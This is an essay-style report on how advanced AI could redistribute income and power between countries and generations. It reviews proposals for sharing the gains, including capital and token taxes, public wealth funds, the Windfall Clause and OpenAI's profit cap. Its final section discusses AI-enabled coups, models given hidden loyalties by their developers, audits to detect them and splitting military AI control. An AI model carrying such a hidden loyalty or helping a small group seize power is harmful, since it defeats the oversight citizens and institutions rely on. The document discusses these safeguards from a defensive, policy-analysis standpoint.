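In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) describe how East Asian countries developed by exporting simple goods made with cheap labour and then moving on to more complex products. The early exports brought in jobs, tax revenue, foreign currency and technical knowledge. South Korea took this path even though advisers had told it that its comparative advantage lay in growing rice.

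Korinek and Stiglitz fear that AI will close this path, because the jobs that rich countries outsource may also be easier to automate. In their model, poor countries export goods that take a lot of labour to make, so anything that lowers the value of labour lowers the price of what they sell. Suppose world output is 100, workers receive 60% of it, and a poor country supplies half the workers and owns no machines, so it earns 30. A new technology then raises output to 110 but cuts the workers' share to 50%. The country now earns 27.5, although the world is richer. The country would gain only if output rose above 120.

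If the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers. No institution can do that between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz think the worst case is a crowded country that sells textiles to buy food, where wages could fall below what people need to survive. They expect that some countries, such as China, will have changed enough to be among the winners.

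The losses need not be permanent. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if capital and labour are the only inputs to production, firms will normally build enough extra capital to leave workers better off in the long run. But workers may not end up better off if production also depends on scarce land or minerals, whose owners may take the gains.

Trammell and Patel consider the later stage, when machines can replace workers altogether. A sewing robot makes as many shirts in Detroit as in Dhaka, so a large supply of workers gives an investor no reason to choose Dhaka. Each country's income would then depend on the capital its people already owned. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both earn and reinvest at the same rate, the first stays twenty times as rich however much both grow.

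Some poor countries own oil or minerals that an automated economy would need. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs that this share will rise soon. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oilfield, resources would probably not give them more than 5% of world income for a long time. They own much less than that, and even resources within a country's borders may belong to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's. AI could also reduce demand for some resources. Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

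The 5% figure is a better guide to relative income than to living standards. Five per cent of today's world output is about $5.5 trillion, or roughly $1,800 a year for each of the poorest three billion people if they received all of it. If the world economy grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, they would get $18,000 each. Resources could end poverty in countries that kept control of them, even if those countries remained far poorer than the owners of the machines.

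### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson argues that advanced AI would let a country use its output to build more chips and robots, which would serve as extra labour and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, and the larger country's lead would widen. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

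Davidson's calculation begins with one country whose output is 50% larger than another's. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the first is 14 years ahead. If the second follows the same path, it stays 14 years behind, but as growth speeds up, that lag becomes a much larger gap in output. The table extends his calculation to several growth rates.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
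|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 73% |
| 5 years | 7 times | 87% |
| 2 years | 128 times | 99% |

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow somewhat like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 72% of the total. The comparison is loose, because a share that can grow eightfold must start below 12.5%, and a small share is probably easier to expand than one that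 is already 25%. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. Competing American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. For example, an American system might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, leaving the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort might come from a group that had seized power or from a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

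In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader replied that secrets would leak much less once AI did all the research, since no human employees would know them. This is plausible for AI training methods, but less so for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leading country claimed most of the rest while it was ahead, other countries could later match its technology and still have far less energy to use. It is unclear whether the leader could claim a larger share of this energy than its share of world output, because other countries would see what was at stake and might resist.

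### Why poor countries might gain most

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons for optimism about AI in poor countries, which have too few doctors, teachers, agricultural experts and capable officials. Training these people can take generations, but AI could supply some of their expertise within a decade. A clinic with no radiologist, for example, benefits more from a machine that reads X-rays than a hospital with ten radiologists does. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecasting system helped small farmers adjust their spending to the risks they faced, and some saved as much as $560. New technology also reaches poor countries sooner than it used to. They adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after rich countries began using it, and computers and the internet after about 20 years.

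Poor countries also have a smaller share of jobs that today's AI can automate. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make substantially more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%, so on these figures poor countries would get almost as much benefit as rich countries with about a third of the risk.

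Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack the reliable electricity that AI tools need. AI built for rich countries can also give bad advice elsewhere. In Nigeria, for example, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Evidence about results is scarce, as only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

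Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect rich countries to gain more from AI than poor ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy that accounts for differences in countries' preparation for AI and access to it. It finds that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would probably not close the gap. In projections published by RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, AI adds 5.4% to output over ten years in the United States, 3.0% to 3.5% in emerging markets and 2.7% in low-income countries, assuming fast productivity growth and no restrictions on access to AI technology.

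Both sets of forecasts are based on the fact that fewer people in poor countries do office work. This protects workers there from automation but also limits how much those countries gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain most, and many emerging economies have fewer of these industries.

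Poor countries could also bear costs before they benefit. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out that interest rates could rise as soon as investors expect rapid growth, which would make it harder for heavily indebted governments to pay what they owe.

None of these projections covers an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. An extra 5.4% over ten years is about half a percentage point a year, and the World Bank's estimates of jobs at risk concern generative AI, which can't sew or harvest. Robots that could do this work would put those jobs at risk too. So the World Bank could be right about the next decade, and Korinek and Stiglitz about a later one.

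Even then, cheap AI could improve people's lives in ways that national income doesn't measure. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain leading models has fallen by over 99%. If a village gets an excellent AI doctor for almost nothing, its people live longer whether or not their country catches up. But people who have lost their wages still need food and fuel, and those may not become cheap.

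### What rich countries would owe

Suppose AI companies in two countries buy cobalt from a third, pay people there to label data, and sell them medical advice. Income per person in the third country rises from $2,000 to $3,000 a year, while in the two AI countries it rises from $50,000 to $500,000. Today's supply chains are already unequal in a similar way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI depends on precarious data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer ones capture the value.

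Rawls would not apply the difference principle here. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that rich societies have a duty to assist "burdened" ones, which lack the resources, skills or political traditions to sustain decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can run its own affairs decently, however poor it remains compared with others. If $3,000 per person is enough to pay for working courts and schools, the third country has no further claim to assistance.

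Rawls used an example to explain why he thought a cut-off was fair. Two countries start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second. He also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and its people's industriousness, and much less on its natural resources.

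Full automation would weaken this defence. If income depended on capital that people already owned when machines took over the work, the third country could have honest officials and diligent citizens and still stay poor. A Rawlsian can reply that the duty of assistance aims at decent institutions, whatever caused the gap in wealth. That position is consistent, but the example no longer supports it, because the people in the example chose their own level of wealth.

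The American philosopher Thomas Nagel also limits equality to fellow citizens, but for a different reason. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that a state forces its rules on people and claims to act in their name, so it must justify to them any inequality those rules create. A company that buys cobalt does neither. On this view, the AI countries must help people in desperate need and must not cheat or coerce them, but they don't have to justify the gap between $3,000 and $500,000.

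Chip export controls can keep a foreign country from building its own AI. Under Nagel's test, the government that imposes them owes the people there no justification as equals, because it doesn't claim to speak for them. Critics object that a state should not be able to escape demands of justice by declining to speak for the people it affects.

Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, rejected these limits in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that no nation deserves the minerals under its soil any more than a person deserves inborn talents, so countries with few resources have a claim on those with many. In the case of AI, the cobalt exporter could therefore owe something to other countries as well as be owed something by them. He also argued, more broadly, that world trade had become a system of cooperation much like a national economy, so the difference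 principle should apply worldwide. The present arrangement would then be unjust if a feasible alternative gave the world's worst-off people more.

The argument from cooperation has the same weakness as limiting justice within a country to people who contribute. If AI companies stopped needing the third country's data workers and cobalt, that country would lose both its income and its claim. Beitz later stopped relying on actual cooperation and held that people count equally because of their capacity to form a sense of justice and a view of the good life. On that view, the third country has the same claim whether or not AI companies need its workers or cobalt.

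The German philosopher Thomas Pogge treats harm as the central issue. He argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that governments of rich countries, and the citizens who support them, violate the rights of the poor by imposing international rules that predictably leave many people without necessities when other rules would not. One of his examples is that anyone who takes power in a country can sell its minerals, and buyers will treat the sale as valid. A company that bought cobalt from a dictator would benefit from this rule. Pogge would object that some people in the third country still couldn't afford food or medicine, if different patent, trade or mineral rules would have prevented it. He would not be objecting to the $500,000.

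People dispute whether such rules harm the poor or merely fail to help them, because the answer depends on what the rules are compared with. This dispute matters less if Korinek and Stiglitz are right that AI could leave some countries worse off than before. But losing customers to a better competitor is not normally a wrong, so Pogge's argument still depends on the claim that the rules themselves are unfair.

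It is easier to defend the claim that people abroad are owed protection from AI's risks. A farmer who has never used AI could still die in a pandemic that someone designed with its help. Nagel accepts that people owe one another basic protection from harm across borders, so he could agree with Beitz and Pogge that the two AI countries must take precautions to protect her. This would entitle her to those precautions, and perhaps to compensation, but not to an equal income.

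### When inheritance decides income

People born later, like people in a country without AI companies, face a world where others already own the capital. Today most of them can acquire some by working and saving for retirement, and the capital they build up makes the next generation's work more productive and raises its wages. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this. A child's prospects would then depend on how much wealth her parents had per child and what fraction they passed on.

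Suppose two couples each have $1 million. One leaves 90% to an only child, who gets $900,000. The other divides 60% among three children, who get $200,000 each. If capital earns 5% a year, the only child has an income of $45,000 and each of the three has $10,000. Today the three could make up much of that difference by working, but they couldn't if nobody would pay for their work. An heir who spent everything would then ruin his descendants as well as himself. If people also lived longer, they might be poor until their parents died at 110.

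Families could guard against reckless heirs with trusts, which let descendants receive income but limit their freedom to spend the capital. Several American states have dropped the old limits on how long a trust can last. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to pay out 5% of their assets a year, but if returns were 20%, a foundation that paid out 5% would still be about 66 times as large after thirty years. Its wealth would grow faster than that of households that spent more of their returns.

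Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the most wealth. If a repeated bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, someone who stakes everything each time will soon be ruined, while someone who always stakes a fifth of her money gets the fastest long-run growth, about 2% per bet. Staking a fifth follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

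New companies now disrupt old fortunes, because a founder with a good idea can become richer than any heir. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns. If wars also ceased and trusts kept heirs from overspending, the result could be lock-in, a distribution of power or wealth so stable that later people can't change it.

That outcome depends on laws staying in force for a very long time. European landowners once used the fee tail to keep estates in the family, and most Western countries abolished it in the past two centuries. Legislatures could end perpetual trusts too. Wealth would be locked in permanently only if its owners could block such reforms, or if AI enforced the original terms regardless of what later legislatures decided.

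### If later people are richer anyway

Rawls gave later generations a claim through his just savings principle. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know when they will live, so they choose the rate of saving they would want earlier generations to have followed. Each generation must pass on enough capital, knowledge and sound institutions for the next to maintain a just society. Once just institutions are secure, a generation need not make its successors any richer, because Rawls did not think a just society had to be wealthy.

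Growth seems to make even this unnecessary. If average income grows by 2% a year, it will be about seven times as high after a century, and at 10% nearly 14,000 times. Asking poor people today to save for such descendants would be like taxing the poor to help the rich. This is a good objection to sacrificing today's incomes to raise later ones, and a reason to spend more of AI's gains on people who are poor now.

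Expected growth does much less to excuse lock-in. An average can rise 14,000-fold while people who inherit nothing still have nothing. Even if everyone were rich, Rawls's principle requires each generation to leave just institutions, which include a fair chance to take part in politics and to compete for positions of power. People who inherited permanent rulers would lack that chance. Preventing lock-in may also require little sacrifice from the present generation, since it can refuse to enforce perpetual trusts without setting aside any resources for later generations.

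Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large changes in society affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two almost nobody alive would have existed under another policy. A woman born in 2200 under a locked-in aristocracy can't say that it made her worse off, provided her life is worth living, because without it she would never have been born. Rawls's principle largely avoids this problem. It sets out what kind of institutions each generation should leave, and a generation can fail to leave them even if no particular person could have had a better life.

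Rawls, however, meant the principle for saving within one society. If the woman lived in a country that had never owned much AI, her ancestors might have had little to leave her. Rawls would give her a claim against other countries only while her society was burdened. On Beitz's view, she could ask why the heirs of two countries should keep an advantage that neither they nor she did anything to earn.

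## How could the gains be shared?

A government can tax the people who own advanced AI and pay the money to everyone else, or it can give more people a share of the ownership before the income arrives. Most governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, which would no longer raise enough if wages became a small share of national income. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when wages make up 60% of it, but only 3% when they make up 10%. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that raising the rate can't solve this, because the most that any wage tax can raise, relative to output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

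### Taxes on capital, spending and inheritance

The obvious replacement is a tax on income from capital. If owners kept investing as before, a 25% tax would raise about 9% of national income when capital income makes up 35% of the total, and 20% when it makes up 80%.

Korinek and Lockwood would concentrate taxes on rents, which are returns above what investors need to go ahead, so that owners keep investing. Suppose investors will build a data centre if it earns 8%, and it earns 30%. The government could take most of the extra 22 percentage points and they would still have built it. But rents are hard to recognise. Someone who backs ten AI start-ups and loses everything on nine needs an enormous profit on the tenth to break even, so a government that taxes the winner and ignores the losers will discourage the next investor.

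As long as people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would make taxes on consumption the main source of revenue. With a constant 25% tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, so the tax takes a fifth of whatever people can spend, whether they earned it or already owned it. It doesn't penalise saving, because later purchases are taxed at the same rate. If the government pays the revenue back to people in equal amounts, the policy moves money from the rich to the poor.

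But a consumption tax collects nothing from a fortune until its owner spends it. The owners of the four firms in the imagined country, who live on $90,000 a year, would pay no more than Ana does, even though they control the whole economy. The tax could therefore pay for everyone's minimum income without reducing anyone's power.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for uses that never lead to human consumption. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting, since whatever people leave untaxed can grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. This assumes that people could still collect the tax.

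Inheritance taxes are meant to stop fortunes from building up across generations, but families pay them only about once a generation. A 40% tax every thirty years takes about as much as a 1.7% annual tax on wealth. A family that earned 5% a year and reinvested it all would still be 2.6 times as rich after thirty years and one payment. If people lived longer and the tax fell due once a century, it would be equivalent to only 0.5% a year. Families can use trusts to avoid the tax altogether, although Britain charges many trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years. An annual wealth tax would be paid more regularly, but its rate would have to rise with returns to take the same share of them. A 2% tax takes two-fifths of a 5% return but only a tenth of a 20% return.

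Owners can also move their profits abroad. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) studied oil and mining companies, whose profits jump when commodity prices rise. About 17% of those windfall profits between 2016 and 2023 ended up in tax havens. An AI company can assign its models to a subsidiary almost anywhere, which a mining company can't do with a mine, so a larger share of AI profits would probably end up in tax havens. To prevent this, Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, but each country that stayed out could attract investment from those that joined.

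### Taxes on chips and tokens

A government could instead tax AI where people use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the units developers use to measure how much customers use their models. The seller would add the surcharge to the customer's bill, so it could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre abroad. But people who run open-weight models on their own chips would not pay the tax, because they buy no tokens.

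The surcharge should probably be a percentage of the price. A fixed surcharge of 10 cents on a batch of tokens that costs $10 adds 1%. The prices of some models have fallen by 99%. After a fall that large, the batch would cost 10 cents, and the same surcharge would double what the buyer pays.

Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes only on final consumers, and a government could collect these through an ordinary sales or value-added tax. A woman who asks an AI to plan her holiday would pay, while a bakery that uses one to plan deliveries would not, because taxing the bakery would push it towards less efficient methods. Similarly, they object to taxing chips at this stage because that makes the equipment that produces the wealth more expensive to build. A chip tax would also raise little at present. Even if it covered all of the $770 billion the largest cloud companies were expected to spend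 in 2026, a 10% rate would bring in $77 billion, or less than $10 for each person in the world.

A separate argument for taxing machines applies while many people still work. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), cited by Korinek and Lockwood, argue that a tax on robots can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. This stops helping once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. The case for taxing AI equipment is therefore strong while there are still wages to protect, weakest when people mainly need the machines to produce as much as possible, and strong again if AI systems begin to keep most of what they produce.

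### Cash for everyone

A basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. Paying each person a fifth of average income would take a fifth of national income, which is half the budget of a government that spends 40% of national income. If output per person grew tenfold and the payment stayed the same in real terms, the payment would take 2%.

Governments could save money by paying only people without jobs, or they could require recipients to work. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding by Korinek and Juelfs that, once labour has lost its economic value, a work requirement makes sense only if working benefits people in ways they don't take into account themselves.

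Anthropic published its own plan in June 2026, when American unemployment was 4.3%. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan sets out responses to unemployment of 5%, 10%, and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. At 10%, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes larger unemployment benefits. It calls for new taxes and permanent support, perhaps including a basic income, only at the unprecedented level, where the company says it is less certain of the right answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

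A company that offers to pay more tax deserves some credit, but unemployment is a poor trigger for the increase because people who take a much worse job still count as employed. Income could therefore shift from workers to owners for years without unemployment reaching 10%. A trigger based on labour's share of national income would respond more directly to that shift, though statisticians often revise that figure.

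### Public funds that own shares

A public fund gives people a claim on profits without a new tax each year. Norway's oil fund invests abroad. Under a budget rule, the government spends about 3% of the fund's value a year, or more than $9,000 per person. Norwegians receive this money as public services and lower taxes rather than as cash.

Alaska shares some of its mineral wealth with residents as cash. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into a permanent fund, and since 1982 residents have received a yearly dividend. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, which is too little to live on. The dividend is also less secure than the fund, whose capital the constitution protects. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve each dividend like any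 other spending, so no individual Alaskan has a right to be paid from the fund.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed an American fund of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed safety nets that would start automatically and dividends to citizens from AI-driven growth. According to the website corsummit, AI companies would provide part of the fund's initial money, and the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory", and the company has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. The amount AI companies contribute matters most in such a plan, because the fund would change very little if they gave it 1% of their shares.

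Under Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, as the LPE Project describes it, the largest AI companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares, giving a public trust half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the trust, halving each existing share's claim on profits. The government would not need cash to acquire the stake, which would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. If the trust paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $800 a year. To pay each American $20,000 a year at the same rate, the companies would have to become 25 times as valuable. That could happen if AI took over most work, but it would be unwise to rely on it before then.

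Existing shareholders would call this confiscation, and investors who expected it to happen again would put less money into the next company. Buying the shares avoids that problem, but economists on the left and right warn that the American government, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to pay for a fund, Prospect reports. Norway and Alaska could use oil revenue for theirs. A government that borrows at 4% to buy AI shares makes money if the shares return 10%, but if they collapse, taxpayers are left with the debt.

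The state could also give the shares directly to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital. A later government would find it harder to take back property than to cancel a payment. But people who need money may sell too early. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who became very rich. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling their shares in an emergency.

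### The Windfall Clause

Taxes and public funds need a political majority, whereas a single firm can promise to share its future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits became larger, relative to the world economy, than any firm's in history. According to the EA Forum's page of the same name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in *Superintelligence*. The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket.

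| Annual profits before tax, as a share of world output | Share of those profits the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $110 trillion and a firm's profits equal 2% of it, or $2.2 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $110 billion, 1% of the next $990 billion ($9.9 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1.1 trillion ($220 billion). The total is about $230 billion, which is 0.209% of world output or 10.5% of the firm's profits.

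That is more than rich governments gave in foreign aid in 2024, but it comes to $28 each if divided equally among 8.3 billion people. A firm whose profits equalled 10% of world output would owe about $240 per person, and one whose profits equalled half of world output would owe about $2,900. The clause could pay for vaccines or help the poorest countries, but on this schedule it could not replace people's wages unless the world economy had also grown enormously.

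O'Keefe and colleagues argue that firms might sign because the promise costs little as long as huge profits are unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They put the present value of its expected donations at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (With a discount rate of exactly 10%, their assumptions give about $1 billion, which hardly affects the argument.) The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could know at the time. The paper compares the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, which later earned him over $5.3 billion.

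The same reasoning implies that signing is getting more expensive. If a firm now has a 20% chance of such profits, the expected cost is twenty times as high, and shareholders have much more reason to object. A firm that signed could also try to hide profits in affiliates or dispute the contract in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest binding affiliates too, and collecting small sums early so that the firm can't later claim it never meant to pay.

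Proponents of the windfall clause accept that taxation might be better overall. The clause's main advantage over a national tax is that the money could go to people in any country, including countries with no AI company to tax. Signing might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models whether firms competing to build transformative AI would join a clause and stay in it. If the winner has to share the prize, each firm has less reason to skip safety work in order to win.

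No leading AI developer is known to have signed one, though the name survives in the Windfall Trust, an organisation that publishes a newsletter on the economics of AI. In 2026 the developers' proposals were mostly about what governments should do.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to binding itself to share its gains. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

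OpenAI gave up the cap in its restructuring of October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose whose investors hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. Each arrangement is better for the nonprofit in different circumstances. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the original cap, and so could receive at most $1 trillion.

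| Total returns to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is very successful, but far less in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap. (This simplifies the terms. Later investors had lower caps, and the foundation can gain extra shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold.) The change also shows that a company's promise provides little security if the company can renegotiate it with its investors just as it starts to look expensive.

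### Grants of computing power and AI access

OpenAI's 2026 document also treats basic access to AI as a public good, like literacy, with free or cheap access points. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate.

An equal share of the world's computing power would be tiny at present. Dividing the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents among 8.3 billion people would give each person about three and a half minutes of one chip a day. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is worth about $40 a year. The share would become valuable if computing power came to do most of the world's work, but people would need to hold a fixed fraction of the total, because a fixed number of chips would lose value as better ones appeared.

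A grant of access to AI would be worth a lot to someone who can't afford a human doctor or lawyer, if the AI could do those jobs well. But it wouldn't pay for food, and most people have no business that could use the spare computing power. They would probably sell it, so a cash payment would be simpler. The grant would also depend on the company running the data centre, which could slow the service down or refuse certain requests.

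### Would plenty make people generous?

All these plans become cheaper relative to the economy as it grows. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that people with very different values should therefore find them easier to accept. In the paper's example, 5% of world output is enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. This would require world output of about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices between countries. Output would have to double roughly six times, which would take about two centuries if it doubled every 35 years, as output per person did over the past century. Superintelligence might make growth enormously faster.

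Someone who cares only slightly about strangers might refuse to give them half of what he has but still agree to give up 5% of an enormous fortune. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that, in a world with fortunes that large, the most important thing is to ensure that those in control care about others at least a little. If a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, giving that much would do nearly all the good available. They also give fairness as a reason to share. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of superintelligence going wrong, so she should share the benefit if it goes well.

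The argument holds for material goods, but many people also care about how they compare with others. In the $40,000 example, average income would be about $800,000, so someone with only the payment would have a twentieth of the average. More output can't give everyone a high rank. But concern for rank need not make the rich oppose the plan. If every owner gives up 5%, their order stays the same, so those who care mainly about being richer than other owners would keep their position.

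People who want control are a more serious problem. An owner who wants others to obey him has a reason to oppose even a very cheap guaranteed income, because people who have that income can refuse him. He may prefer a generous payment that he can stop. Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to aims that nobody directly opposes, so this objection doesn't refute it, but that limit excludes the case in which people most need protection. They also suggest that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives. That seems true, but those who get close to seizing power may well be exceptions.

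Sharing also doesn't happen automatically just because it is cheap. Around 800 million people live in extreme poverty today. Giving each of them another dollar a day would cost about $290 billion a year, less than 0.3% of world output, and governments have not done it. Delivering the money would be hard in some countries, but that can't be the whole explanation. Richer people would find it easier to share, but someone would still have to persuade or force them to do it, preferably while the public can still bargain with its votes and work.

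The table compares the proposals, assuming each works as its supporters intend. Security means how hard it would be for a government or company to take the benefit away.

| Proposal | Minimum income | Smaller gap | Ownership | Security against withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital and inheritance | Only if the government pays out the revenue | Yes, if rates keep up with returns | No | Low, since a later parliament can repeal them |
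| Taxes on spending or tokens | Only if the government pays out the revenue | In spending, but much less in wealth | No | Low, for the same reason |
| Cash for everyone | Yes | Somewhat | No | Medium if it is a legal right, otherwise low |
| Public fund | Only if it is very large and pays dividends | Yes, if it holds a large stake | Yes, through the state | High for a constitutionally protected fund, lower for its dividends |
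| Shares for each person | Only if the companies pay enough | Yes, if the stakes are large | Yes | Fairly high, unless people sell |
| Windfall Clause | No, unless the world economy has grown enormously | A little | No, unless the firm pays in shares | Medium, if courts enforce the contract |
| Computing power or AI access | No, unless the share becomes very valuable | A little | Only if people own the chips | Low if a company runs the service |

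## How could control over AI be shared?

A guaranteed income would protect Ana's standard of living, but the owners of the four firms could still order their AI systems to surround the parliament. To prevent that, a country has to limit what any small group can make AI do. The table shows four of the limits that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose in *AI-enabled coups*.

| Measure | Whom it restrains | Who enforces it |
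|---|---|---|
| Published rules on what AI may do | Anyone who gives the AI orders | The developer, through training and monitoring, and courts if a contract or law contains the rules |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | The developer's executives and staff | Outside auditors, if they can get access |
| Shared access to the strongest systems | Any small group that would otherwise have them to itself | The developer, unless a law requires sharing |
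| Government purchase from several suppliers | Each supplier | The officials who buy the systems and the legislature that funds them |

Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Davidson and colleagues want these documents to forbid the models to help with coups. They also want armies to ensure that no single person commands enough military AI to take over. An army could put small groups of machines under different officers, or require several officials to approve any order to a large group. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any revolt.

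Such rules are hard to enforce when each step of a plot is legal. One conversation with a model isn't enough to determine whether a request for lobbying advice is part of a plan to abolish elections. Developers would have to keep records and look for patterns across many conversations, and a plotter must not be able to choose who reviews those records.

Auditors would look for hidden aims that do not show up when a model is tested. To do this well, they would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally its training code. Davidson and colleagues also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could detect later tampering. A fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that an executive had inserted before training finished. Having different teams control different stages of development would make such a loyalty harder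 to insert.

How widely to share access depends on what the AI can do. Davidson and colleagues would ideally let everyone use AI that gives strategic advice. If that were too dangerous, they would give legislators from all parties, auditors and many company employees the same access as the head of state. People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. Only a few people would have access to AI that can design weapons, and several government bodies would oversee its use.

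Buying from several suppliers can lower the risk that most of an army's robots have a hidden loyalty, but it raises the risk that some do. Suppose an army buys all its robots from one company, and there is a 5% chance that the company has given them a hidden loyalty. If the army instead buys a third from each of three independent companies with the same risk, the chance that two or more have done so falls to 0.7%, but the chance that at least one has is 14%. The army is safer only if the other two-thirds would stop a disloyal third, which soldiers in past coups often failed to do. It gains nothing if all three companies use AI from the same developer.

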